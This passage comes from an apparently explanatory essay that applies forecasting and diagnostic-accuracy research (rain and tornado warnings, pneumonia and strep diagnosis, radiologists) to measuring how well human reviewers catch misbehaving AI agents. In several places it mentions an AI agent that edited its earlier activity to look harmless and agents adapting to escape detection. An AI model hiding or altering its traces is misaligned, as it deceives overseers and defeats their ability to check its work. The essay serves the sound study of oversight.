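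| Component | What it depends on for a code reviewer | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental predictability | Whether harmful changes leave a recorded trace | Record more of what the agent does |
| Fidelity of the information system | Whether the trace reaches her screen intact | Improve the display |
| Match between environment and forecaster | Whether she relies on the right cues, in the right proportions | Teach her which cues matter |
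| Reliability of information acquisition | Whether she reads the same cue the same way each time | Define the cues, make them easier to read, allow more time |
| Reliability of information processing | Whether she weighs the same readings the same way each time | Use a checklist or formula, or average several reviewers |
| Conditional bias | Whether her probabilities vary as much as her knowledge justifies | Recalibrate, or show her her record |
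| Unconditional bias | Whether her average suspicion equals the base rate | Recalibrate, or tell her the base rate |

Only the two biases are calibration faults. The other five faults lower resolution, and a better display is the obvious fix for just one of them.

Predictability and fidelity are easy to confuse. Kirlik and Strauss illustrate predictability with a coin that someone flips in a locked room. Nobody outside can guess the result correctly more than half the time on average, however skilled they are. Their example of fidelity is a submarine display that shows everything the sensors pick up. Its fidelity is perfect even if the sea is so noisy that the sensors pick up little of use. In the AISI incident, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. If the website kept no copy of the original, the edit destroyed the trace and lowered predictability. If it kept a history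 that the maintainer's page didn't show, the trace survived and the problem was fidelity.

Fidelity is the correlation between badness and the best prediction from what is on the reviewer's screen, divided by the correlation between badness and a prediction from the agent's full logs. Suppose the prediction from the logs correlates 0.9 with whether a change is bad, and the best prediction from the screen correlates 0.54. Fidelity is then 0.54 ÷ 0.9 = 0.6. The reliability of information acquisition is the correlation between the reviewer's judgements and the cue values on the screen, divided by the correlation between her judgements and her own notes of those cues. If these correlations are 0.81 and 0.9, reliability is 0.81 ÷ 0.9 = 0.9.

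A reviewer who never opens the test results may still score perfectly on information acquisition, because her judgements follow the cues she does read, and the formula that predicts them gives the test results a weight of zero. The formula would be the same if she read every test result and thought it irrelevant, and the match is lower in both cases. Her acquisition score falls when she opens the results only on some days, or sometimes misreads them. A low match alone therefore does not justify teaching her which cues matter, because she may already know and not be looking.

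### Which repair gains most

Because the five factors multiply, improving the weakest one usually offers the largest gain. Suppose fidelity is 0.6 and the other four factors are 0.9. The correlation between judgement and outcome is then 0.6 × 0.9⁴ = 0.39. Training the reviewer to use cues perfectly would raise the match to 1 and the correlation to 0.44. A display that raised fidelity to 0.9 would instead raise the correlation to 0.59. Even a reviewer who was perfect in all three human factors would reach only 0.54 with the old display. A judge with no bias has a skill of r², so the new display would raise an unbiased reviewer's skill from 0.15 to 0.35.

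A second reviewer has a good display (fidelity 0.9) but poor knowledge (match 0.6). Her correlation is also 0.39, so nobody could tell the two reviewers apart by their results. For her, a perfect display would raise the correlation only to 0.44, while training that raised the match to 0.9 would bring it to 0.59. If the weak factor were environmental predictability, neither change would help much, and the team would have to record new information about the agent's work.

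The factors also affect how much each repair is worth. Perfecting the match adds 0.04 when fidelity is 0.6 and 0.07 when it is 0.9, so the same course could look disappointing in one team and worthwhile in another. In the newsletter of the Brunswik Society (1994), the physician Roy Poses describes a possible case of one weak factor hiding the others. He and his colleagues asked emergency doctors to predict what would happen to patients with heart failure, and recorded how busy, tired and short of sleep the doctors were. The predictions were poor in general and stress made little clear difference. One of the explanations Poses suggests is that the doctors may never have known which cues mattered, so stress had no knowledge to disrupt. (He also suggests that the measures of stress may have been inadequate.)

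A repair rarely changes only one factor. Kaufmann and colleagues list the number of cues among the things that affect how consistent people are. A crowded new display might raise fidelity from 0.6 to 0.9 but make the reviewer less consistent, lowering her reliability of processing from 0.9 to 0.6. The correlation would still be 0.39, and the team might conclude that the added information was useless.

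A fault in the tools can even cause miscalibration. Suppose an unbiased reviewer has a correlation of 0.59, and her display then deteriorates, lowering the correlation to 0.39. If her probabilities remain as spread out as before, they are now too extreme for what she knows, and conditional bias rises from zero to about 0.04. Her skill falls to 0.12, but it would have been 0.15 if she had moved her estimates closer to the base rate. Someone looking only at her calibration might send her on a course about overconfidence, although her confidence was justified until the display changed.

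### Inconsistent judgement

Different people often judge the same cues differently, and Kaufmann and colleagues note that a single person does too. This inconsistency lowers resolution even when the person's knowledge is perfect. In the example of Ana, Ben and Chloe, 40 of the 100 changes to the login code were bad, as were 10 of the other 900. A reviewer who knew this and always applied it would give each login change a 40% chance of being bad and every other change about 1%, and her resolution would be 0.0136. Suppose she overlooks a random half of the login changes and gives those 1% too. Her resolution falls to 0.0064, and at the team's threshold of 20% she catches 20 bad changes instead of 40.

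She would learn nothing new from a lesson about the login code, and the file names are already on her screen. She needs something that applies her own rule every time, such as a checklist or a formula fitted to her past judgements. In the numerical example above, making both human reliabilities perfect would raise the correlation from 0.39 to 0.49, without the reviewer learning anything about AI. A team can check for this fault by giving a reviewer the same output twice, some weeks apart, and comparing her answers, even if the team doesn't know which outputs are bad.

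But a formula might lose the expertise that makes a reviewer useful. Stewart, Moninger and colleagues tested how much of forecasters' judgement a simple formula captures (*Analysis of Expert Judgment in a Hail Forecasting Experiment*, 1989, reprinted in Hammond and Lusk, *Effects of Stress on Judgment and Decision Making In Dynamic Tasks*, 1991). They compared meteorologists' hail forecasts with those of an expert system (a computer program meant to reproduce expert reasoning) and of additive models, which multiply each cue by a fixed weight and add up the results. To simplify the problem, they gave all the forecasters the same information, so the forecasters only had to combine it and didn't have to get it from the radar themselves.

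The additive model came closer to the meteorologists' forecasts than the expert system did, and it captured most of their skill. So in this task, a formula could largely take over combining the cues, and little of the skill depended on recognising complicated combinations of them. The forecasters didn't have to read the radar themselves, so the experiment couldn't measure how much accuracy they lose when they do.

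Hammond and Lusk summarise two other studies, both about forecasting microbursts, sudden downdraughts that endanger aircraft. In one, forecasters received exact values for the warning signs and estimated the probability of a microburst. A linear model again described their judgements adequately, and they agreed only modestly with one another. The other study restored the step of judging the warning signs, by having forecasters watch storms develop, much as they would at work. They agreed even less about the probability, and hardly at all about the value of the sign they considered most important, although they were experts who had worked together for years.

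Disagreement limits accuracy even if nobody knows who is right. When two people's readings of a cue are uncorrelated, they can't both correlate with its true value by more than 0.71. A related analysis in the same report found that the forecasters perceived the raw radar data alike but drew different inferences from it, and disagreed more about signs that were further removed from the data. A sharper radar picture probably wouldn't have reduced this disagreement much. Forecasters would have needed a common definition of each sign, or training in how to recognise it. Better displays alone may therefore not fix problems with information acquisition.

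### Applying the model to text and code

The usual version of the lens model assumes that cues add up, so that a suspicious feature raises the risk by the same amount regardless of the other cues. This assumption often works well for weather. In the Brunswik Society newsletter, Stewart reports a study of temperature and precipitation forecasts by four people and a numerical model, in which a linear model accounted for most of the skill. Several forecasters shared some non-linear habits, but these did not improve their forecasts.

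Text can easily violate the assumption. A chatbot might recommend doses of a medicine, half of them for adults and half for children, and in each group give an adult's dose half the time and a child's dose the other half. An answer is wrong when the dose doesn't match the patient's age, so neither age nor dose alone correlates with error. The best additive formula using both cues also has zero correlation with error, which would suggest that the errors are unpredictable. But a pharmacist who compares age with dose catches every error. In the full lens model equation, all of her success would appear in the term containing C, which Stewart and Lusk's product leaves out.

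Adding a third cue, "the dose suits the patient's age", makes the additive formula work perfectly. But whoever builds the formula has to think of that cue first, and much of the skill of reading text or code lies in noticing which facts belong together. For example, a deleted test may be harmless if the feature it tested is also gone, but alarming if the feature is still there. Kirlik and Strauss note that the two formulas need not be linear regressions and could be built from rules instead. A rule-based version suits code better, although somebody still has to find the rules.

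The additive assumption does less harm when cues are correlated. Stewart simulated an outcome that was the product of three cues, and a judge who added the cues with equal weights. The judge did poorly when the cues were unrelated. Even a slight correlation between the cues brought the match close to 1, and with moderate correlations the additive model became a good approximation. A match near 1 can still accompany poor judgement. If the three cues follow bell curves centred on zero and correlate by 0.1 with one another, the judge has the best possible additive rule, so her match is 1. But her judgements correlate only 0.18 with the outcome, because additive rules fit this problem badly.

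The model also requires a number for every cue. A program can measure how many files a change touches, how many tests it deletes and how old the submitting account is. Scoring whether an explanation sounds evasive, or whether the code matches its description, is much harder. As in the microburst studies, a team can have several reviewers rate such qualities separately before giving an overall probability. If the ratings barely agree, the team has found a problem without fitting any formula. Asking reviewers how they decide is a poor substitute, because Hammond and Lusk found that experts' descriptions of their own thinking differed from the results of the quantitative analysis.

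Comparisons between teams need similar base rates because correlation, like resolution, depends on the base rate. Reviewer A's correlation would fall from 0.70 to 0.31 if bad outputs dropped from 10% of the total to 1%. If her suspicions followed a single cue, the whole drop would appear in the model as lower environmental predictability, even if the cue separated bad from good outputs just as well as before.

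All of these estimates come from past cases, and an agent that hides what it did can make a cue worthless after the team has measured it. Kirlik and Strauss acknowledge that the full analysis needs a lot of data, which may be unrealistic to collect in the field. A smaller experiment can answer part of the question. The team gives reviewers the cue values, as the hail researchers did, and compares their resolution with their resolution when they have to find the values themselves. If resolution is much higher when the values are given, the reviewers know how to use the information but are failing to get it, because of the display or because of how they read it. If resolution is no higher, either the reviewers don't know what the cues mean, or they apply that knowledge inconsistently, or the cues contain too little information.

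## What do weather forecasters show?

The hail and microburst studies tested a few forecasters in artificial conditions. Everyday forecasting has left a far larger record, because weather services have long compared their forecasts with what happened. *Survey of Common Verification Methods in Meteorology* (Stanski, Wilson and Burrows, 1989) says that Canada's weather service, which dates from 1871, first did this to justify itself to Parliament.

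### Rain forecasts

In 1965 the US National Weather Service began attaching a probability of rain to its public forecasts nationwide. Murphy and Winkler (1973), in *Subjective Probability Forecasting Experiments in Meteorology*, give the official definition. A 30% chance of rain today means that points in the forecast area have, on average, a 30% chance of getting at least 0.01 inch. The reading at one official rain gauge then determines whether it counts as having rained.

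In *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, Murphy and Winkler (1977) reported on several US programmes and concluded that forecasters could give reliable probabilities for rain and for the day's highest and lowest temperatures. In *Diagnostic verification of probability forecasts*, Murphy and Winkler (1992) examined the rain forecasts one quality at a time. The forecasts were relatively well calibrated, unbiased and skilful, but they lacked some resolution, discrimination and refinement. Lacking refinement means that the probabilities were not close enough to 0% or 100%.

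Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain on each of 100 days, and it rains on 30 of them. She is perfectly calibrated. A better-informed forecaster might have given 10% on 50 of those days and 50% on the other 50, and also been perfectly calibrated. The first forecaster's Brier score for these days is 0.21 and the second's is 0.17, and the difference is entirely due to resolution.

Murphy and Winkler noted that the results varied with the season, with how far ahead the forecast looked, and with whether a person or a statistical model had made it. Canadian records suggest one reason for the seasonal difference. At four Canadian stations in 1982–85, yes-or-no forecasts of rain or snow were usually right more often in winter than in summer, and Stanski and colleagues explain that summer showers vary over small distances and are hard to place. (The percentage of correct forecasts also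 depends on how often it rains, so this is only rough evidence about resolution.)

Murphy and Winkler (1973) describe an experiment in St Louis that tested whether forecasters could distinguish between the chances of rain at different places. Between November 1972 and March 1973, 14 forecasters gave separate probabilities for five rain gauges around the city, on about 770 occasions. They could choose from 13 values, mostly ten percentage points apart. The probabilities for the five gauges hardly differed, with an average variance of 0.001. The variance would be the same if the probability for one gauge differed from the other four by ten points on half the occasions, and all five matched on the rest.

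The forecasters may have been right to treat the gauges alike, because St Louis has no mountains or coast to create local differences and winter weather tends to cover wide areas. Or the chances may have differed between gauges and the forecasters couldn't tell. Murphy and Winkler raise both possibilities, which are different components on Stewart and Lusk's list. We can't tell from the stated probabilities alone which one applies.

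### Why rain forecasters are well calibrated

Rain forecasters practise every day and learn the outcome within a day or so. They have long records of how often it rains, and they state their beliefs as numbers, which their employer can score. These advantages usually come together, so we can't tell from the good calibration of rain forecasts how much each one contributes. A few findings do concern individual advantages.

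Repetition matters partly because a forecaster needs many forecasts to detect her own miscalibration, especially for rare events. If she says 30% on 100 occasions when the true frequency is 40%, she can expect about 40 rainy days instead of 30. Random variation typically moves that count by about five either way, so she has a fair chance of noticing. If she says 2% when the truth is 4%, she can expect four events in 100 forecasts instead of two, but random variation moves that count by about two. She would need about 400 forecasts for equally clear evidence of her error, and about 4,000 if she said 0.2% when the truth was 0.4%. Someone who forecasts rare events can therefore stay badly calibrated through years of practice.

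Practice at one question may not carry over to another, even a closely related one. The St Louis forecasters also estimated the chance of rain somewhere in the area, which they did not normally do. This can't be lower than the chance at any single gauge, and when showers are scattered it should be higher. The forecasters made it equal to their highest gauge probability on 89% of occasions and lower on 8%. The same people were almost perfectly consistent on quantities closer to their daily work. These were tests of consistency, because Murphy and Winkler did not yet have the rainfall data to check calibration. But they give some reason to doubt that a reviewer whose suspicions are well calibrated for code would automatically be well calibrated for medical advice.

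The temperature results, however, suggest that experience of outcomes matters more than the habit of publishing probabilities. Public forecasts gave temperatures without probabilities, yet forecasters in the 1977 paper gave reliable probabilities for them. They had been predicting temperatures and seeing the results for years. Someone still has to collect probabilities to measure calibration.

Knowing the base rate makes calibration easier and less impressive. Like Ben with his code changes, a forecaster could give the usual frequency of rain every day and be well calibrated. Murphy and Winkler found the US rain forecasts skilful, which means they were better than this.

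Theoretical understanding of probability seems to matter less for calibration than one might expect. *Probability Forecasts* (1974) describes a survey in which Murphy and Winkler sent 1,015 questionnaires to National Weather Service offices in 1972 and got 689 back. They found some confusion about probability among forecasters and recommended training. Forecasters also disagreed about what "precipitation" meant, and often used definitions other than the official one. Yet the reports of good calibration came from the same service a few years later. Training may have helped in between, but the survey gives no evidence that confused forecasters were worse calibrated.

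About half the forecasters in the survey said that how they thought the public understood forecasts affected the probabilities they gave. Some moved their probabilities towards a definite yes or no, and others towards the usual frequency of rain. A proper score discourages this. A forecaster who believes 70% and says 90% worsens her expected Brier score by 0.04. The survey suggests that scoring hadn't removed the temptation, and an overseer whose manager dislikes delays could face a similar one.

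### Tornado warnings and the threshold

Tornado warnings are yes-or-no decisions, so their records contain no stated probabilities and can't show calibration. The records are much better for studying thresholds. Accuracy is a useless measure for such rare events. According to CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, Sergeant John Finley claimed his forecasts were 95.6% to 98.6% accurate, and a critic replied that forecasting "no tornado" every time would have achieved 98.2%.

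The National Weather Service reports the detection rate, which is the share of tornadoes that it warned about, and the false-alarm ratio, which is the share of warnings that no tornado followed. The formula for d-prime uses the false-alarm rate, which is the share of tornado-free situations in which forecasters issue a warning. That rate can't be calculated directly because nobody counts the occasions when forecasters rightly did nothing. In 2004 Harold Brooks of the National Severe Storms Laboratory assumed that one in ten of the situations that forecasters seriously consider produces a tornado, which let him estimate d-prime and the threshold separately.

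Brooks concluded that the quality of tornado warnings improved from the late 1980s into the 1990s, but that for most of the 1990s forecasters mainly lowered their threshold for issuing them. They caught many more tornadoes, and the false-alarm ratio rose slightly. Harvey and colleagues also recommend signal detection theory for weather forecasts, because the usual measures of skill don't always separate accuracy from decision strategy.

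Tornado warnings changed more sharply in 2012. In *Long-Term Performance Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings*, Brooks and Correia (2018) analysed warnings from 1986 to 2016, counting a tornado as detected only if the warning came before it began. The detection rate rose from about 25% to nearly 70% by the early 2000s and stayed near that level through 2011, when it was 70%. It fell to 63% in 2012 and averaged 51% over the next four years. In an earlier summary, *Warnings (Tornado) Facts*, Brooks and Correia (2016) reported that the false-alarm ratio fell by about six percentage points as detection fell.

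Someone who saw only the detection rate would think forecasters had become much worse at recognising tornadoes. The table combines the published figures, using false-alarm ratios of 75% for the earlier period and 69% for the later one. It is approximate, partly because one warning can cover several tornadoes.

| | 2008–11 | 2013–16 |
|---|---|---|
| Tornadoes warned of in advance, per 100 | 66 | 51 |
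| False alarms per 100 tornadoes | 198 | 113 |
| d-prime, on Brooks's assumption | 1.18 | 1.17 |
| Criterion | 0.18 | 0.56 |

Discrimination barely changed. Forecasters were requiring more evidence before they issued a warning, even though the service had not officially changed its procedures. Brooks and Correia connect this with calls for fewer false alarms after the tornadoes of spring 2011, particularly the one in Joplin, Missouri.

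Other explanations fit less well. If storms had become harder to forecast, false alarms should have risen along with misses, but they fell. The mix of weak and strong tornadoes was similar in both periods, and the small difference accounts for less than a tenth of the drop in detection. The most persuasive comparison is with severe thunderstorm warnings, which had not come under the same pressure to reduce false alarms and whose performance hardly changed in 2012.

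A higher threshold is probably not the whole explanation for the fall in detections, because typical warnings also shortened from 45 minutes to 30. A tornado that touches down 40 minutes after a warning would once have counted as detected and might now count as a miss, even if forecasters' threshold had not changed. Brooks and Correia treat this as a secondary cause. Shorter warnings give a tornado less time to arrive, so they should, if anything, increase the false-alarm ratio. The fall in that ratio is therefore better evidence of a higher threshold than the fall in detections is.

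For every 100 tornadoes, forecasters using the new threshold missed 15 more and raised about 85 fewer false alarms. That is an improvement only if a miss does less than about 5.7 times as much harm as a false alarm. Brooks and Correia knew of no work that estimated these harms. The additional misses were mostly weak tornadoes, which makes the change easier to defend, although lead times shortened for strong tornadoes too.

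Glahn (2005), replying to Brooks's original analysis, questioned the assumption that one in ten difficult situations produces a tornado. He asked how sensitive the results were to this share, and whether it might have changed as difficult cases became easy. The level of d-prime depends heavily on it. The figures in the table imply that d-prime fell from 1.67 to 1.58 if the share is 5%, and rose from 0.43 to 0.60 if it is 20%. Neither change shows a collapse in discrimination, and the numbers of misses and false alarms per 100 tornadoes don't depend on the assumption.

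Glahn's point about a changing share is harder to answer. In *The Relationship Between ROC, Performance, and the Quality-Decision Threshold Diagrams*, Brooks (2020) argues that a different share changes the numbers but not the pattern. This only addresses a share that is wrong but constant. If the share drifted over the 1990s, part of the apparent drop in the threshold could be something else. The case for 2012 is stronger because the change was sudden and thunderstorm warnings provide a comparison.

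The same calculation shows why a manager can't reduce errors just by demanding fewer. Brooks recalls wondering in the early 2000s whether it was reasonable to aim for 80% detection and a 50% false-alarm ratio. On his one-in-ten assumption, this would need a d-prime of about 2.2, nearly twice the 1.18 in the table, so forecasters couldn't have achieved it by changing their warning threshold. He also quotes an opinion that there was no excuse for a false-alarm ratio above 25%. Forecasters with a d-prime of 1.18 could meet that standard only by warning so rarely that they caught about 3% of tornadoes, if the bell-curve model holds at such extremes. An organisation that punishes reviewers for false alarms may likewise get fewer false alarms without any improvement in reviewers' ability to spot misbehaviour.

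### What improved discrimination

Tornado forecasters became better at telling dangerous storms from harmless ones. Brooks and Correia find improvements in d-prime in the early 1990s and again in the early 2000s. They attribute the first mainly to a new network of Doppler radars, which gave forecasters new cues by measuring the motion of wind and rain inside storms. In its *NWS Tornado Warning History*, the National Severe Storms Laboratory (NSSL) also credits new guidance on interpreting these cues, based on a research project called VORTEX.

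The effects of better tools and training are hard to separate. Glahn notes that warnings had already begun to improve before the first of these radars arrived in June 1992, and mentions networks of volunteer spotters and better use of verification data. Training was a major part of the radar programme. Over the same years forecasters also got better computer models, workstations that displayed different kinds of data together, and a simulator for practising on past storms. Glahn thinks all of these contributed. The history is therefore poor evidence that either better tools or training would have worked alone.

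A more recent method at least shows where forecasters do worse than expected given the weather. Anderson-Frey and Brooks (2021), in *Compared to What?*, studied 16,232 tornado events and 49,740 warnings from 2003–17. For each, they measured the instability of the surrounding air and how much the wind changed with height. They then compared how well forecasters did in particular seasons and at particular times of day with how well forecasters usually did in similar conditions.

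| | Expected detection | Actual detection | Expected false-alarm ratio | Actual false-alarm ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | 68.7% | 70.7% | 75.5% | 73.1% |
| Summer | 61.3% | 57.6% | 75.4% | 77.5% |
| Autumn | 62.5% | 64.6% | 76.0% | 79.1% |
| Night | 66.8% | 63.5% | 75.3% | 79.0% |

At night and in summer, forecasters detected fewer tornadoes than expected, and a larger share of their warnings were false. These results suggest poorer discrimination, because a change in the warning threshold would normally raise both detection and the false-alarm ratio or lower both, as it did in 2012. In autumn, both were higher than expected, which looks more like a lower threshold.

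The type of storm made a larger difference. Forecasters gave advance warning of 77% of tornadoes from one kind of supercell, a large rotating thunderstorm, compared with the 69% expected from the conditions. For tornadoes from long lines of storms, they warned of 48%, compared with an expected 64%. Anderson-Frey and Brooks suggest that results like these could direct training and research to where they would help most. But the expected rates are based on only two measurements, which leave out a great deal, including the distinctive radar patterns that supercells often produce. The shortfall for storm lines might mean that forecasters understand them badly, or that there are fewer signs for forecasters to see.

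*Evaluation of NWS Watch and Warning Performance* is similarly ambiguous. It found that in 1997–2007 forecasters detected far more tornadoes, with slightly fewer false alarms, when a tornado watch (an earlier notice that conditions favour tornadoes) was already in force. Watches may make forecasters more attentive, or they may cover the days when tornadoes are easiest to predict.

Human forecasts have also long depended on machine forecasts. *Probability Forecasting in Meteorology* (Murphy and Winkler, 1984) reports that the National Weather Service was by then using statistical procedures to produce probabilities for many kinds of weather. A forecaster who starts from a model's output may get most of her resolution from it. Measuring what she adds requires comparing her score with the model's on the same days.

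### Where the comparison with AI oversight breaks down

Unlike a storm, an AI agent may adapt to escape detection once its overseers have learned what to look for. The agent in the AISI incident edited its earlier activity after someone challenged its code. Rain forecasters can also rely on decades of records, while a company may replace the AI model its reviewers are checking, and last year's cues and base rate may not apply to the new one.

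Forecasters usually find out what happened, regardless of what they predicted. This is less true of tornadoes than of rain. Glahn points out that staff have more reason to look for a tornado where they expected one, and that warnings are hard to confirm in sparsely populated areas. Some apparent false alarms may therefore have been correct warnings of tornadoes that nobody saw. Tornadoes that were neither seen nor warned of are missing from the record, which makes the detection rate look better than it is.

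Overseers of AI face this problem more often, because nobody may ever check the outputs they accept. Their decisions can also prevent the outcome they would have learned from. A reviewer who rejects a suspicious code change may never learn whether it would have done harm, whereas a tornado warning has no effect on whether the tornado forms.

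## What do clinicians show?

Doctors, like overseers of AI, often don't find out whether their judgments were right. They may never learn whether a patient they sent home was ill, and treatment can erase the evidence. They also seldom write down a probability. To measure their calibration and discrimination, researchers have to ask for probabilities and then verify every patient's condition, including patients nobody suspected of being ill.

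### Pneumonia

*Physicians' Use of Probabilistic Information in a Real Clinical Setting* (1981, reprinted in 2009), by Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead, describes a study at an outpatient clinic. Physicians estimated the probability of pneumonia for about 1,500 patients with a cough, and every patient then had a chest X-ray, whatever the physician thought. Without that rule, the researchers would mostly have seen X-rays of patients whom the physicians already suspected of having pneumonia. *Two Studies of Good Clinical Judgment*, by Christensen-Szalanski, reports that physicians were more likely to order an X-ray when they thought pneumonia more probable.

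When the physicians put the chance of pneumonia at 90%, only 20% of the patients had it, according to *Cognitive Limitations and Methods for Improving Judgments* (Dawson, 1995), a review of research on medical judgement. An estimate of 20% would have improved the average Brier score for these patients from 0.65 to 0.16.

The physicians overestimated the probability of pneumonia, but they were sensitive to which symptoms were more informative, both when a symptom was present and when it was absent. Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead also concluded that the physicians appeared to use base rates correctly in their clinical judgements. This is compatible with their overestimates, because a physician can correctly judge that one condition is more common than another and still overestimate the probability of both.

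A similar study by Dawson and Speroff gives clearer evidence of how well clinicians' estimates ranked patients. The estimates were poorly calibrated and had a ROC area of 0.73, compared with 0.5 for guessing, so they ranked patients better than chance but with many mistakes.

Part of the shortfall in discrimination may come from neglecting normal findings. In Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead's *Physicians' Misunderstanding of Normal Findings*, clinicians treating acute cough misused informative normal findings. The paper suggests several causes, including that patients emphasise what is wrong with them and that people find it hard to reason about absent problems. This is in some tension with the earlier result about absent symptoms. Perhaps the physicians knew roughly which absences mattered but gave them too little weight.

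### Sore throats

Physicians did worse at identifying streptococcal infection ("strep"), the bacterial cause of some sore throats. Dawson describes a 1985 study by Poses and colleagues in which experienced physicians estimated the chance of strep in adults at 62% on average. Dawson reports that 8% of the patients had it, while the original paper's abstract gives 4.9%. Even using the 8% figure, the gap between the averages alone adds at least 0.29 to the Brier score. Giving every patient an 8% chance would have scored about 0.07.

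The ROC area was only 0.67, so these physicians also had a serious discrimination problem. On the bell-curve model, that area corresponds to a d-prime of about 0.6. Suppose 80 of 1,000 patients have strep. Even after recalibration, physicians with that d-prime would have to treat about 540 patients without strep in order to treat 64 of the 80 who have it.

In *Does clinical error contribute to unnecessary antibiotic use?*, McIsaac and Butler linked family physicians' estimates of the probability of strep to their prescriptions for 517 patients with sore throats. Two thirds of the antibiotics went to patients whose throat cultures were negative. The physicians had overestimated the probability of strep by an average of 33.2% in those cases, compared with 6.9% in the other cases.

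A false belief that strep was likely probably did cause some of the unnecessary prescriptions. But the link is partly built into the comparison, because physicians prescribe more readily when they think strep is likely, and a prescription counts as unnecessary only when the culture is negative. The comparison also can't show whether the estimate or the decision came first. A physician who has already decided to prescribe may give a higher estimate to match.

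### Survival of seriously ill patients

Doctors' forecasts of death can be checked against a definite outcome. In SUPPORT, a large American study of seriously ill hospital patients, physicians estimated the probability that each patient would survive two months and six months. Dawson reports that their estimates had an ROC area of 0.78 and generally overestimated mortality. The physicians were also more accurate when they were more confident, which many other studies of judgement have not found.

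Arkes and colleagues used these estimates to introduce doctors to Yates's covariance decomposition. *The Covariance Decomposition of the Probability Score* (1995) compares physicians with their patients and with the relatives or others who made decisions for the patients. For each group it reports the bias, the slope (the average chance given to survivors minus the average given to those who died) and the scatter (the variation unrelated to who survived).

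The physicians had the best overall scores but not always the least bias or scatter. They were too pessimistic. Most patients chose the most optimistic answer, which kept their scatter low. Low scatter can be a sign that someone isn't distinguishing between cases. If everyone in a group states a 95% chance of survival, the group has no scatter, but it also has no slope, because the estimate is the same for those who live and those who die.

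The study also produced a statistical model that used the patient's illness and physiological measurements. *The SUPPORT Prognostic Model* reports that it discriminated as well as the physicians did, as measured by ROC area, and was slightly better calibrated. Combining its predictions with the physicians' estimates improved accuracy further. Those estimates should have added little if the physicians had only reproduced the model's information with some error, so they apparently noticed things the model left out.

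Doctors are not always pessimistic about survival. Lamont and Christakis argued that doctors make large and systematically optimistic errors about patients with terminal cancer. Zhong and Lynn, replying from the SUPPORT side, thought this seemed to contrast with SUPPORT's experience. The two bodies of work concern different patients, so both may be right. A correction based on one group of patients could then make predictions worse for another.

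### Starting estimates and test results

*Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing* (Morgan, Pineles and colleagues, 2021) is a more recent survey that shows where in a diagnosis clinicians' probability estimates go wrong. Of the 723 primary care practitioners approached in the United States, 553 answered every question. Just over half were still in training. The respondents read short case descriptions and estimated the probability of disease before a test, after a positive result and after a negative one. An expert panel worked out the correct ranges from published research.

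| Disease and test | Before the test: estimate (evidence) | After a positive result | After a negative result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, chest X-ray | 80% (25–42%) | 95% (46–65%) | 50% (10–19%) |
| Breast cancer, mammogram | 5% (0.2–0.3%) | 50% (3–9%) | 5% (under 0.05%) |
| Restricted blood flow to the heart, exercise test | 10% (1–4.4%) | 70% (2–11%) | 5% (0.43–2.5%) |
| Urinary tract infection, urine culture | 20% (0–1%) | 80% (0–8.3%) | 5% (0–0.11%) |

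The median estimates in the table are all too high. To find out why, Morgan and colleagues calculated the likelihood ratio each person had implicitly used, which is the number by which a test result multiplies the odds of disease. For a positive chest X-ray, the median ratio was 4.8, while the evidence supports 2.6.

For pneumonia, most of the error came from the starting estimate, before the X-ray. Someone who starts at 80% and applies the correct ratio of 2.6 still reaches 91%. Someone who starts at 33%, which is within the evidence range, and applies the exaggerated ratio of 4.8 reaches 71%, which is much closer to the truth. For the exercise test, the respondents' median ratio was 21 when it should have been between 2 and 2.7, so even a sensible starting estimate of 3% would have risen to 39%. Morgan and colleagues attribute the overestimates mostly to the starting probabilities, but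 for this test the respondents' overconfidence in the result added more to the error.

Clinicians' estimates after a negative mammogram had a median likelihood ratio of 1.0, meaning the result didn't change the estimated odds of cancer. Based on the evidence, it should cut those odds to a quarter or less. Recalibration can correct for clinicians exaggerating a result, because the patients are still in the right order. It can't correct for clinicians ignoring a result, because their estimates no longer distinguish patients who tested negative from those who haven't been tested.

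The survey can't measure how well these practitioners discriminate, because each of them judged only one invented patient per disease. David Larson of the American College of Radiology made a different objection in AuntMinnie's *Health practitioners overestimate likelihood of disease, study says*, which was that the survey basically tested whether a database is better than a human expert at retrieving information. That is a fair point about breast cancer, where a doctor could look up the rate, but it is less convincing for a question that supplied all the numbers. In that question, a disease affects 1 person in 1,000, and a test detects every case but is also positive for 5% of healthy people. The median answer for the chance of disease after a positive result was 95%, but the correct answer is 2%, because testing 1,000 people gives one true positive and about 50 false ones.

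Some of the apparent error may come from differing definitions, as it did when weather forecasters disagreed about what counted as "precipitation". The man in the urine case had no pain or difficulty urinating, and the panel didn't count bacteria without symptoms as an infection. A respondent who counted any positive culture as an infection would say that infection was nearly certain.

### Skill and threshold among radiologists

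*Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill* (Chan, Gentzkow and Yu, 2022) examined how differences in skill affect the decisions doctors make at work, which none of the studies above shows. It used chest X-rays from emergency departments run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs, where radiologists differed widely in how often they diagnosed pneumonia. Economists had usually attributed such differences to preferences, meaning that some people demand more evidence than others.

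The study depends on how hospitals assign X-rays to radiologists. Within a hospital, whoever is on duty reads the next X-ray, so over many cases each radiologist should get a similar mix of patients. If one of them diagnoses pneumonia more often, the difference comes from the radiologist rather than the patients. Some of the misses also showed up in the data, because patients who went home without a diagnosis sometimes turned out to have pneumonia soon afterwards.

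Suppose a share b of all patients have pneumonia. A radiologist diagnoses a share d of all patients and misses a share m. Then

Hit rate = 1 − m/b

False-alarm rate = (d − b + m)/(1 − b)

Random assignment makes b the same for every radiologist, but b remains unknown because nobody checks every diagnosis. Chan, Gentzkow and Yu therefore needed further assumptions to estimate each radiologist's skill exactly.

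They could test the preference explanation without knowing b. If all radiologists were equally skilled and differed only in threshold, those who diagnosed more patients would miss fewer cases, because each extra diagnosis would either catch a real case or be a false alarm. But radiologists who diagnosed more pneumonia also tended to miss more of it, which differences in threshold alone can't explain.

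Their explanation is that radiologists consider a miss worse than a false alarm, so those who are less sure what they are seeing diagnose pneumonia more readily. In an invented example, two radiologists each see 1,000 patients, of whom 100 have pneumonia. The skilled one has a d-prime of 3 and the less skilled one 1.5. A miss is nine times as harmful as a false alarm, so both diagnose anyone with at least a 10% chance of pneumonia.

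| | Diagnosed | Misses | False alarms | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled | 153 | 7 | 60 | 123 |
| Less skilled | 281 | 23 | 204 | 411 |
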